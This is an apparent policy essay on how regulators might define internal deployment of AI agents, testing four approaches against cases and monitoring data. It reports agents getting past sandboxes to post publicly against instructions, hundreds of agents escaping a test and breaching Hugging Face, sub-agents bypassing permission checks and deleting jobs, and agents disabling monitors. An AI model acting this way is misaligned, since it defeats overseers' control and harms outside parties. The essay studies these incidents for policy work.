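Defenders of continuous assessment can fairly answer that live monitors, not public reports, are meant to catch an agent while it is misbehaving. The report lets outsiders judge whether the monitors work. The August report also publicly corrected the earlier rating, even though the contractors' platforms were neither a new product nor a release. The EU's Code of Practice similarly doesn't rely on a single assessment before release.

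Averages are a harder problem because they can obscure a line of research that agents run on their own. Suppose a developer has 50 lines of research of equal size, and people take part in 49 of them. In the fiftieth, agents choose the experiments, run them, review the results and build on them. Only 2% of the research is fully automated, but that line could produce the company's next model. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want developers to flag every line of research in which agents lead all the tasks.

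Company-wide reporting can reveal such cases. Mowshowitz lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems Anthropic disclosed in August. But Anthropic chose to describe that case separately. To require separate descriptions, a regulator would have to specify which systems need one, and the obvious criteria are what the systems can access and how much they do without approval.

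### Who has to say no

A developer can assess its systems constantly without ever reaching a point at which someone must refuse to go further. Each report may find slightly more risk than the last, while agents gain permissions between reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic's policy has this weakness. He describes the policy as a plan the company can change at any time, rather than a set of commitments. He does credit it with including points at which senior executives, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a major advance in capabilities.

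Developers sometimes withdraw a model without a formal trigger. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model in July because of how it behaved, with no new deployment to prompt the decision. But that decision was voluntary. If OpenAI had kept the model in use, a regulator relying only on a general duty to "assess risk continuously" would have struggled to show that the company had broken the law.

Governments could also refuse to allow an internal deployment. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, and another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. These powers are useful once officials know about a danger, but they are a poor substitute for deciding beforehand whether an agent should get access to the training code.

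The companies and researchers closest to this view still treat internal deployment as a distinct step. The August report has a section on Anthropic's review before internal deployment, and Pistillo and colleagues include internal deployment among the decisions that people might reserve for themselves. Continuous assessment therefore doesn't replace a definition of internal deployment, but it makes mistakes in the definition less serious, because a system that the definition wrongly excludes still gets some scrutiny.

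As a result, the definition can also be narrower. It only has to determine when work must stop until a person approves the next step, since systems are assessed whether or not they meet it. For agents inside a developer, approval would be needed at points that include when an agent gains write access to training code, runs with weaker monitoring, or becomes the basis of the next model. A researcher could briefly examine an unfinished checkpoint under the general duty to assess risk, without separate approval.

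## Five cases tested against the four views

This section tests whether existing definitions already cover agents that nobody is chatting with, which is worth knowing before anyone writes a new one. The five cases below are invented, but each resembles work that developers have described. They all take place at one company and use the same finished, unreleased model. They differ only in how the company runs the model.

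| Case | Who the user is | What the agents may touch | What needs approval | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised edits | An engineer, present throughout | One part of the training code | Every edit | 1 |
| Overnight task | The engineer who assigned it, now asleep | A private copy of the training code, and two small training runs | Merging the finished change | 1 |
| Alert response | Nobody at the time, though the infrastructure team set it up | Logs, and the settings of training jobs | Changes to code, but not to settings | Up to 12 |
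| Sub-agents | A researcher, who instructs only the first agent | The cluster, and training data that several teams share | Spending above a limit | 150 |
| Sealed test | Nobody, though a safety team runs the test | Practice targets inside a sandbox | Nothing during the test | 1,000, each working alone |

In the sealed test, the safety team measures how well the model can break into computers. It gives each agent a practice target and no internet connection. The other cases are ordinary engineering and research.

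The verdicts depend on how each view is worded. Under the state laws behind the availability view, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The employee-use view takes its test from OpenAI's phrase "employees use models for practical work". The permissions-and-autonomy column applies the illustrative rule, which requires at least two of the three criteria of reach, approval and number. The continuous-assessment view needs no trigger, because its duties apply throughout development.

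| Case | Availability | Employee-use | Permissions-and-autonomy | Continuous-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised edits | Not deployed | Internally deployed | Not deployed (reach only) | Duties apply |
| Overnight task | Not deployed | Internally deployed | Depends on how the engineer checks the change | Duties apply |
| Alert response | Not deployed | Internally deployed, if setting up an agent counts as using it | Internally deployed (reach, approval) | Duties apply |
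| Sub-agents | Not deployed | First agent internally deployed, the rest open to dispute | Internally deployed (all three) | Duties apply |
| Sealed test | Not deployed | Not deployed | Not deployed on paper (approval only) | Duties apply |

### Where the views part

If the company began selling the model next week, every answer in the availability column would change, even though the agents would be doing the same work. The word "deploy" in these laws therefore does not distinguish one supervised edit from 150 unsupervised experiments.

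The separate duties on "internal use" in California and New York already cover every case except possibly the sealed test. In that case, the company could argue that testing a model is part of developing it, and a regulator could reply that running a thousand copies for days is use in any ordinary sense.

Even where those duties apply, they require little. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in the state laws requires a company's safety practices to meet a minimum standard. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not of whether the plans are adequate.

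The employee-use and permissions-and-autonomy views differ most clearly on the supervised edits. The first counts them as internal deployment because an employee is using the model for practical work, while the second does not because the agent can't put anything into effect alone. The employee-use view works better if the concern is that the engineer might misuse the model. If the concern is a flawed edit, the engineer's approval is already a safeguard, but it can weaken. After two hundred edits in an afternoon, the engineer may be accepting changes without reading them, which would make the agent more autonomous even though nobody had changed its settings.

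For the overnight task, suppose the engineer reads a one-page summary in the morning, sees that the scores have gone up, and merges 3,000 lines of changed code. A person formally approved the change, but if approval counts only when that person has the information to refuse, the agent in effect merged the code itself and meets both the reach and approval tests. On that reading, the company could not tell at six in the evening whether it was starting an internal deployment, because the answer would depend on how carefully someone read the next day. It would be more workable to judge the review process than the reviewer. Under that test, the overnight agent is internally deployed unless the company's software blocks a merge until a reviewer has gone through the change file by file.

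The employee-use view covers the alert agent only if "use" is read broadly, and a company could dispute that reading. The illustrative rule covers it on either reading, because the agent can change the settings of training jobs without asking. The rule would not cover an agent that only reads logs and posts a diagnosis within an hour, since that agent would meet none of the tests. The employee-use view would treat the two agents alike.

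The sub-agents can count as "internally deployed" under both views, but the two views can still lead to different actions. On the employee-use view, the company has nothing new to assess when the first agent starts the others, because it cleared the researcher to use the model months ago. Under the illustrative rule, the company must assess the group before it can run.

Only the continuous-assessment view clearly covers the sealed test. The staff who run it are studying the model, which counts as research under OpenAI's scheme. Anthropic draws a similar line, and its August report treats sandboxing in evaluations separately from sandboxing in internal deployments. The illustrative rule also does badly here. Each agent is supposed to work alone and reach only its practice target, so the agents meet only the approval test, however many copies run. They would also meet the number test if they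 found a way to share information, because they would then be a coordinated group, and the reach test if the sandbox leaked. But the company might discover either problem only after the test had gone wrong, and it can't reliably apply a definition based on access unless it knows what its agents can access.

An agent's safeguards may depend on whether it runs in a common coding tool, a factor that none of the four views mentions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document, states that one of Anthropic's offline monitors, which read prompts as well as outputs, covered 25% of potentially consequential actions from common coding tools but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. An agent in a standard coding tool, with an engineer watching, could therefore have received far more of this monitoring than one started by a script. According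 to the post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed why it had withdrawn its long-running model from staff. In one incident, the model was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions ask participants to submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour getting past its sandbox restrictions, then followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's.

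OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records cite it. When the company Prime Intellect tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, Opus found the submission, used its discoveries and credited it. So a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use had contributed to the work of a competitor's model.

OpenAI describes the GitHub incident as part of "an internal evaluation" but says it responded to such incidents by pausing "internal deployment". Both descriptions can be true. The model was in limited internal use at the time, so on the employee-use view OpenAI had internally deployed it, although this run was a test. On the availability view, the model wasn't deployed at all. The illustrative rule would probably have excluded the run as planned. A single agent working for hours meets the rule's approval test, but as far as OpenAI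 knew, this one could act on outside computers only by posting to Slack. The continuous-assessment view would have covered it throughout.

A different label would probably not have prevented the incident. OpenAI was already treating the model as an internal deployment, with limited access and some monitoring. But its controls mostly checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would approve. No label could have required OpenAI to use a monitor that followed a whole run and could pause it, because the company had not yet built one.

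After building that monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines under its owner's account and tried and failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. The replays are limited evidence because the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action each time. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

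A label might have affected disclosure more than prevention. Transformer calculated that OpenAI told the public about the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company publicised the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning the incident.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were closest to the sealed test. OpenAI was measuring the cyber capabilities of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, and a stronger pre-release model. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days.

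*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the board also made the agents more capable, because they used exploits that other agents had posted there. The foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

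OpenAI and Transformer give this event conflicting labels, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office has added a third. Its *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces that the state has joined a coalition of 15, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. If that means a release to customers, it is wrong. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had not released one of the two models. The availability view therefore gives different answers for the two models, because customers could use the other one, though presumably not in the unrestricted form that OpenAI was testing.

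The illustrative rule would have had the same problem here as in the sealed test. An assessment of the test as OpenAI planned it would presumably have treated the agents as separate and their targets as contained. One of the functional triggers that Kwon and Casper consider, whether a system runs with reduced safeguards, would have worked better because OpenAI knew it had removed the guardrails, whatever it believed about the sandbox.

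OpenAI lacked monitoring that noticed the escape and brought in a person quickly. It later replayed the recorded activity under its new system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran this test, so the result may make the system look better than it is. Still, 30 hours is a wide margin, even for a team that responds slowly.

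Calling the test an internal deployment might have helped. OpenAI had restored the long-running model several weeks before 20 July, with a monitor that reviewed whole runs. So when the agents escaped, the company was probably already using roughly the right kind of monitor on an internally deployed model. But when that monitor paused a session, it alerted the user, who examined the run and decided whether to continue. The agents in the test had no user, so OpenAI would have had to redesign the monitor as well as extend it to the test.

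A new definition of deployment would have helped less with incident reporting. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the attack seemingly would not qualify as a reportable incident under California, New York or Illinois law. Arnold attributes this to the laws' high threshold for an incident, and calling the agents "deployed" would not lower that threshold.

### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

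Anthropic's August report describes an accident that resembles the sub-agents case. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents without the usual permission checks, and one sub-agent deleted many jobs. Automated offline monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents. According to the blog post on the report, Anthropic found out about these agents because of the deletion.

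Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this. Without one, it is hard to tell a mistake from something worse, even with a careful investigation afterwards.

The availability view would not count the agents as deployed, because no customer was involved. The employee-use view would count them as internally deployed, because an employee had started them for the company's work. They would very likely have met the illustrative rule's tests too, given the sensitive cluster and the missing permission checks. The employee-use view and the illustrative rule agree here, though they disagree about much else, and the agents still ran without monitoring.

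The permissions-and-autonomy view might have helped if Anthropic had set a limit on the sub-agents' access and enforced it in software, because the old instructions could not have bypassed such a limit. A rule that only required a new assessment whenever permissions grew would have depended on somebody noticing the growth, and apparently nobody had revisited the instructions. According to the post, Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, adds that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

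Anthropic has also studied interference between agents deliberately. In one experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published the day before the risk report, three agents had to rewrite the same software in different programming languages, and their conflicting goals eventually led to sabotage. None of the agents was deployed in the usual sense, but three teams at a real company could easily create the same situation by accident. The illustrative rule would miss this situation because it groups agents only if they share a goal or if one starts or instructs the others. Agents with write access to the same files would need to be assessed together even if they were working against each other.

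### Whether a different label would have helped

The cases of the long-running model and Anthropic's sub-agents support the argument that reclassification would change little. Both were already internal deployments on the employee-use view, but one developer had not yet built the monitoring it needed, and the other's monitoring did not cover the employee concerned. Monitoring can also fail once it is in place. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that internally deployed agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

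The review that comes with the label may also be limited. Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's formal review before internal deployment, which for Model 2 included a trial in places with better controls. But he notes that it is much shorter than the review before a release and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Its evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. He suggests the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since that use may pose the greatest danger.

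His more basic objection, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, is that if models routinely get around their instructions to finish a task, catching each attempt won't work for long, because the models will get better at evading the monitors. On this argument, the label matters much less than whether the company should be running the model at all.

The best evidence that labels matter is that Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without its biological-weapons filters. According to Mowshowitz, the filters were off because the traffic was flagged "internal use", although the contractors worked for outside vendors. If Anthropic had marked the traffic as external, the filters would presumably have stayed on. The label was a software setting that directly controlled a safeguard, whereas changing a word in a policy document would have had no effect until someone acted on it.

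California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows that a state can sue without settling what counts as deployment. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" models without adequate safeguards and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Neither claim depends on whether the agents had users.

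The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

If California wins, the court could order the safeguards that were missing. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. But the state sued four months after the attack and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A duty that applied before the test would have helped Hugging Face much more.

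OpenAI has since made its oversight depend less on whether something is labelled internal deployment. It now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations as well as internal use of Codex, according to Business Today. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued, and their first work covers models "during training and internal use". One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He adds that the assessors don't have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

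These arrangements are mostly voluntary, and OpenAI could narrow them. A law could require the most important one, live monitoring with a person on call to respond, whenever a developer tests agents for dangerous capabilities with their usual safeguards removed. That requirement would have applied to OpenAI's July test before the first agent started, even if everyone had agreed that the agents were not deployed.

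## Whether autonomy, permissions and numbers can be measured

A law that defined internal deployment by permissions and autonomy would work only if a regulator could check a company's claims about both. If the law also counted agents, as the illustrative rule does, the regulator would need a reliable count too. Developers have published more about autonomy than about permissions, and their figures on autonomy and the number of agents use units they chose themselves.

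### Rating autonomy from AL0 to AL5

The six-step scale that Anthropic uses comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks each involves, which economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too broad to track AI research. One listed task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, describes almost everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI systems automate each one.

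| Level | Label | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
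| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI describes its ratings as "quite subjective", and the line between AL3 and AL4 is especially hard to draw. In the experiment with the training-data filter, the researcher wrote one paragraph and the agent did nearly everything else, but it probably needed help launching the two training runs. A rater might choose AL4 because the agent completed most of the task from a broad request, or AL3 because the experiment would have failed without a person.

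Most of Anthropic's research falls close to that line. According to the company's August 2026 figures, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude led 26% of AI R&D work, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3. If one in ten of those AL3 ratings was too low, Claude actually led about 32% of the work.

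Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it notes in its September paper on measuring the pace of AI development. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, and a model that rates autonomy could have the same weakness. It could also lack information. If two researchers design an experiment over lunch and then give an agent a short request to run it, a rater that sees only the agent's transcript might attribute the design to the agent. The rater might also wrongly rate a session as closely supervised when an employee approved every step without reading any of them.

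People could check for such errors by rating a random sample of the work and publishing how often they agreed with the model. The same rater should also score both the February and August records, because a change of rater could account for part of the rise from under 1% to 26%.

An agent's share of the work also depends on how the company weights tasks. If an agent leads nine ten-minute tasks and only assists with a tenth task that takes a researcher a month, it leads 90% of the tasks but about 1% of the hours. Both percentages are correct, so a reporting rule would have to specify whether to count tasks or hours.

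Even accurate ratings wouldn't show whether an agent meets a legal test for autonomy. The scale describes how people and AI divide a task, but the illustrative rule depends on how long an agent can work without approval. An agent could lead a five-minute repair or a three-day investigation, and both would be rated AL4. The ratings are also assigned to work, not agents, so they don't show which agents did the work or what those agents could have done without permission.

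Anthropic's data on its customers are closer to what the legal test would require. The Decoder reported that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in over 40% of their sessions. Software can record this setting, so nobody has to judge who led the work. A developer could calculate the same figure for its own staff. But the figure doesn't show how long each session lasted or whether the user watched throughout, ready to interrupt. The developer would also need to report the longest time each agent worked between human decisions, including agents that no employee had started.

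OpenAI uses Epoch AI's task categories but reports how often agents succeed at each kind of task rather than automation levels, which measure what people let agents do. A company whose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks might still have a person watch every run. The two companies' figures therefore can't show which of them has given its agents more autonomy.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a company divides each line of research into six equal phases, and agents lead 26% of all the phases. If those phases are scattered at random, agents will lead all six in about 0.03% of the lines. If they are concentrated in particular lines, agents could lead every phase in 26% of them. The company would report the same average in both cases, but in the second, more than a quarter of its research would run with people only supervising and approving.

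This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. Every phase could be at AL4, with an employee approving each result, and none at AL5. Pistillo and colleagues propose a flag that would reveal such lines of research, but a company could easily avoid it by keeping one minor task at AL3 or by combining an automated line with another that employees run. The standard would need to define a line of research, perhaps as all the work that leads to one change in a model.

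The task list includes choosing the next experiment and committing a large amount of computing power to a project, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that it also omits safety-critical decisions such as relaxing the monitoring of agents. A company could hand that decision to an agent without changing any of its automation figures.

Epoch AI also acknowledges that future AI systems may not follow human research methods. For example, agents might not need to write a memo on their results if they can pass the information to one another in some other way. The ratings would then gradually cover less of what agents do, because memo writing would disappear from the rated work and new tasks with no human equivalent might never be added to the list.

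### Checking what agents can reach

Permissions should be easier to check than autonomy, because software already enforces many of them. A code repository's settings determine which accounts can merge changes, and the scheduler that allocates AI chips can record which account submitted each job. An auditor could compare these settings and records with the company's report.

Pistillo and colleagues would measure computing power first, and it is one of the few permissions with a natural unit. They cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with "all the most brilliant people in the world" but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today.

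An auditor would still need to distinguish what agents are allowed to spend from what they actually spend. If a team's agents may spend $50,000 a week on experiments without approval but normally spend $8,000, the $50,000 limit shows what they could do if something went wrong. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of model time a day, but that figure is actual spending on running models, so it doesn't show how large an experiment an agent could launch by itself.

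Access to training runs and evaluation suites has no such unit, but a company can list it by type. An agent might be able to read a training run's results, start a run, change its settings or stop it. For evaluation suites, permission to read can be nearly as serious as permission to edit. An agent that can read the test questions and prepares training data could put the answers into the next model's training data, by accident or on purpose. That model would look more capable or safer than it is.

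Permissions are harder to measure when an AI classifier decides whether to block each action as an agent attempts it. Pistillo and colleagues quote a passage saying that users of such a tool can change "what categories to block, [and] what exceptions to carve out". Two engineers with identical accounts could therefore run agents with different permissions in practice. Developers warn against treating these classifiers as a guarantee of security. A legal test should treat an action that only a classifier has approved as unapproved, because no person decided on it.

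Written permission settings can also be wrong. Anthropic's sub-agents that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster had started without the usual permission checks because of old instructions, and a list of permissions might not have included those instructions. The auditor could test for such errors by putting a harmless marker file in a protected part of the training code and having an agent try to change it. If the agent succeeded, the company would learn, without risking any damage, that its records were wrong.

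### What counts as one agent

A researcher asks an agent to compare two filters. The agent starts two sub-agents and stops for the night. In the morning, a new instance reads the first one's notes and continues the work. The researcher would probably say that one agent did the work. Counting every instance would give four, and counting only those running at the same time would give at most three.

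A count of the agents running at one moment also doesn't show how many agents a company starts. The average number running equals the number started per hour multiplied by the average number of hours each one lasts. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each ran for an hour, the company would start 720,000 a day, compared with 30,000 a day if each ran for a full day. A monitor that examined agents only when they started would have to examine 24 times as many in the first case.

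The unit for counting deployments should probably depend on the duty. One safety assessment can cover thousands of near-identical instances, but live monitoring has to cover every instance, since any of them might receive a bad instruction. If a law used the same unit for both, it would require either an unmanageable number of assessments or too little monitoring.

It is less obvious that the number of agents should matter. A thousand agents that can only read a file can't change it. A company could argue that if it sets permissions correctly, more copies only get more work done, so a test based on their number would penalise scale without reducing danger.

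That argument fails when each agent has its own allowance. If an agent may spend $500 on experiments without approval, 10,000 agents may together spend $5 million, which could pay for a training run that the company would never let one agent start alone. A shared limit would prevent this, but small chances of failure also add up across runs. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage, and the runs were independent, a company that started 720,000 runs a day would have about a 51% chance of at least one such failure on any given day.

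Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, however. A shared flaw might cause no trouble for months, then affect thousands of agents together when someone changes a standard instruction. The average number of failures could be the same as with independent runs, but staff would have to deal with them all at once. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way around a restriction can also tell the others, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

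Running more agents therefore adds risk even when no agent's permissions change, but this does not imply any particular threshold. Instead of a fixed limit like the one in the illustrative rule, a law could base the limit on how many agents a company has shown it can monitor and stop.

### How much of agents' work people read

Anthropic's offline monitoring, which examines transcripts after the agents have acted, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The company reports that this is one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. People read about 50 transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human safety reviewers therefore see roughly one in every one million to two million transcripts.

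The calculation assumes that the flags and the flag rate come from the same monitoring layer over similar periods, and that the 50 transcripts were among those flagged. It covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It also assumes that every transcript represents the same amount of work, which is probably the weakest assumption.

If the platform's 30,000 agents ran all week, they would run for about five million hours in total. Spread over 50 million to 100 million transcripts, that averages three to six minutes each, including any time an agent spent waiting. This is hard to reconcile with agents that work for hours. Perhaps the company divides a long run into many transcripts, or the monitoring covers a lot of short traffic that the company doesn't count as agents. If an average run produced 100 transcripts and people never read two from the same run, they would see part of 0.005%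 to 0.01% of runs, which is still tiny but a hundred times the headline figure.

OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories for review, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This looks at least ten times higher than Anthropic's figure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI supervises its agents more closely. Escalating a case isn't the same as a person reading it in full, and OpenAI's "trajectory" may be longer than Anthropic's "transcript".

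Neither percentage measures all human oversight. Engineers read some of the code that agents submit, researchers examine experimental results, and employees in interactive sessions answer agents' questions. The 50 transcripts are only those that reach human safety reviewers after a series of automated filters. Programmers rarely read the machine code their compilers produce, and their software still mostly does what they intend. But compilers are far more predictable than AI models, so the comparison supports using automated review only where somebody has tested the reviewer.

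The value of reading 50 transcripts depends almost entirely on how the company chooses them. Suppose 100 of 100 million transcripts in a week show an agent doing something dangerous. A reviewer who picked 50 at random would almost certainly find none of them. If the company's filters ranked the dangerous ones highest, all 50 could be dangerous, and the reviewer would have good reason to stop the agents involved. If the filters missed the dangerous behaviour, the reviewer might read 5,000 flagged transcripts and find none of the 100.

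Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", in a passage Pistillo and colleagues quote. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. So the percentage of transcripts that people read is much better known than the more important figure, the percentage of serious problems they catch.

Random human checks alone can't supply that figure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one transcript in 100,000 was dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random transcripts and find no dangerous ones. At 50 transcripts a week, this would take 115 years. Even a rate just below that limit could mean 500 to 1,000 dangerous transcripts a week.

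Planting known flaws, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, is much more practical because the company knows how many there are to find. They compare this to the rules for American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They caution that the tests would probably overstate how often flaws are caught in ordinary work, since people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A company would need to plant the flaws without warning and make them resemble what its agents might really do.

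### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI R&D at Anthropic. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, spending on agents, and internal documents about autonomous research, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

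METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Statistical uncertainty alone gives that figure a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

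Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Staff said the gain came mainly from AI assistance, not fully autonomous work. Infobae also reports METR's caution that the index could exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

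METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. An estimate based only on released models would have been too low. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October.

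Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because individual productivity doesn't translate directly into faster company progress. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

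METR had raised similar doubts about the survey of 16 employees in Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A regulator that asked employees how autonomous their agents were should expect the same difficulty.

The public saw much less than METR did. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, discloses the removal but can't include the missing evidence. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR because it considered it too sensitive. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was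 dropped midway through the project, leaving outsiders with almost no way to verify the claim it would have tested.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to a regulator that can keep them confidential. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

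METR's independence has limits too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, but that AI companies give it free access to their models. METR needs the companies' cooperation to do this kind of assessment. However, its conclusions don't seem to favour Anthropic. It found that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

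The disagreement was over a small margin. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI's boost to Anthropic's research as significant but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was literally true on that figure, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

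METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which separately assesses the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two informed parties with access to the same private report could therefore disagree about whether a threshold had been reached. A legal definition that depended on how much AI speeds up research would be open to the same dispute, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

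Permissions would be easier to verify than acceleration. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. An assessor could test whether an agent can merge changes to the training code without a person's approval. The answer would usually be definite and would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models. A full list of agents' permissions would help hackers, so the company would have to submit it confidentially, but the assessor could still publish whether it was accurate.

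METR's assessment didn't include a check of the agents' permissions. The published summary of its data lists agent spending and documents about the agents' autonomous contributions, but no record of what the agents could access. Anthropic also invited METR in, but a regulator that wanted to verify permissions at every frontier developer would need a legal right to the records.
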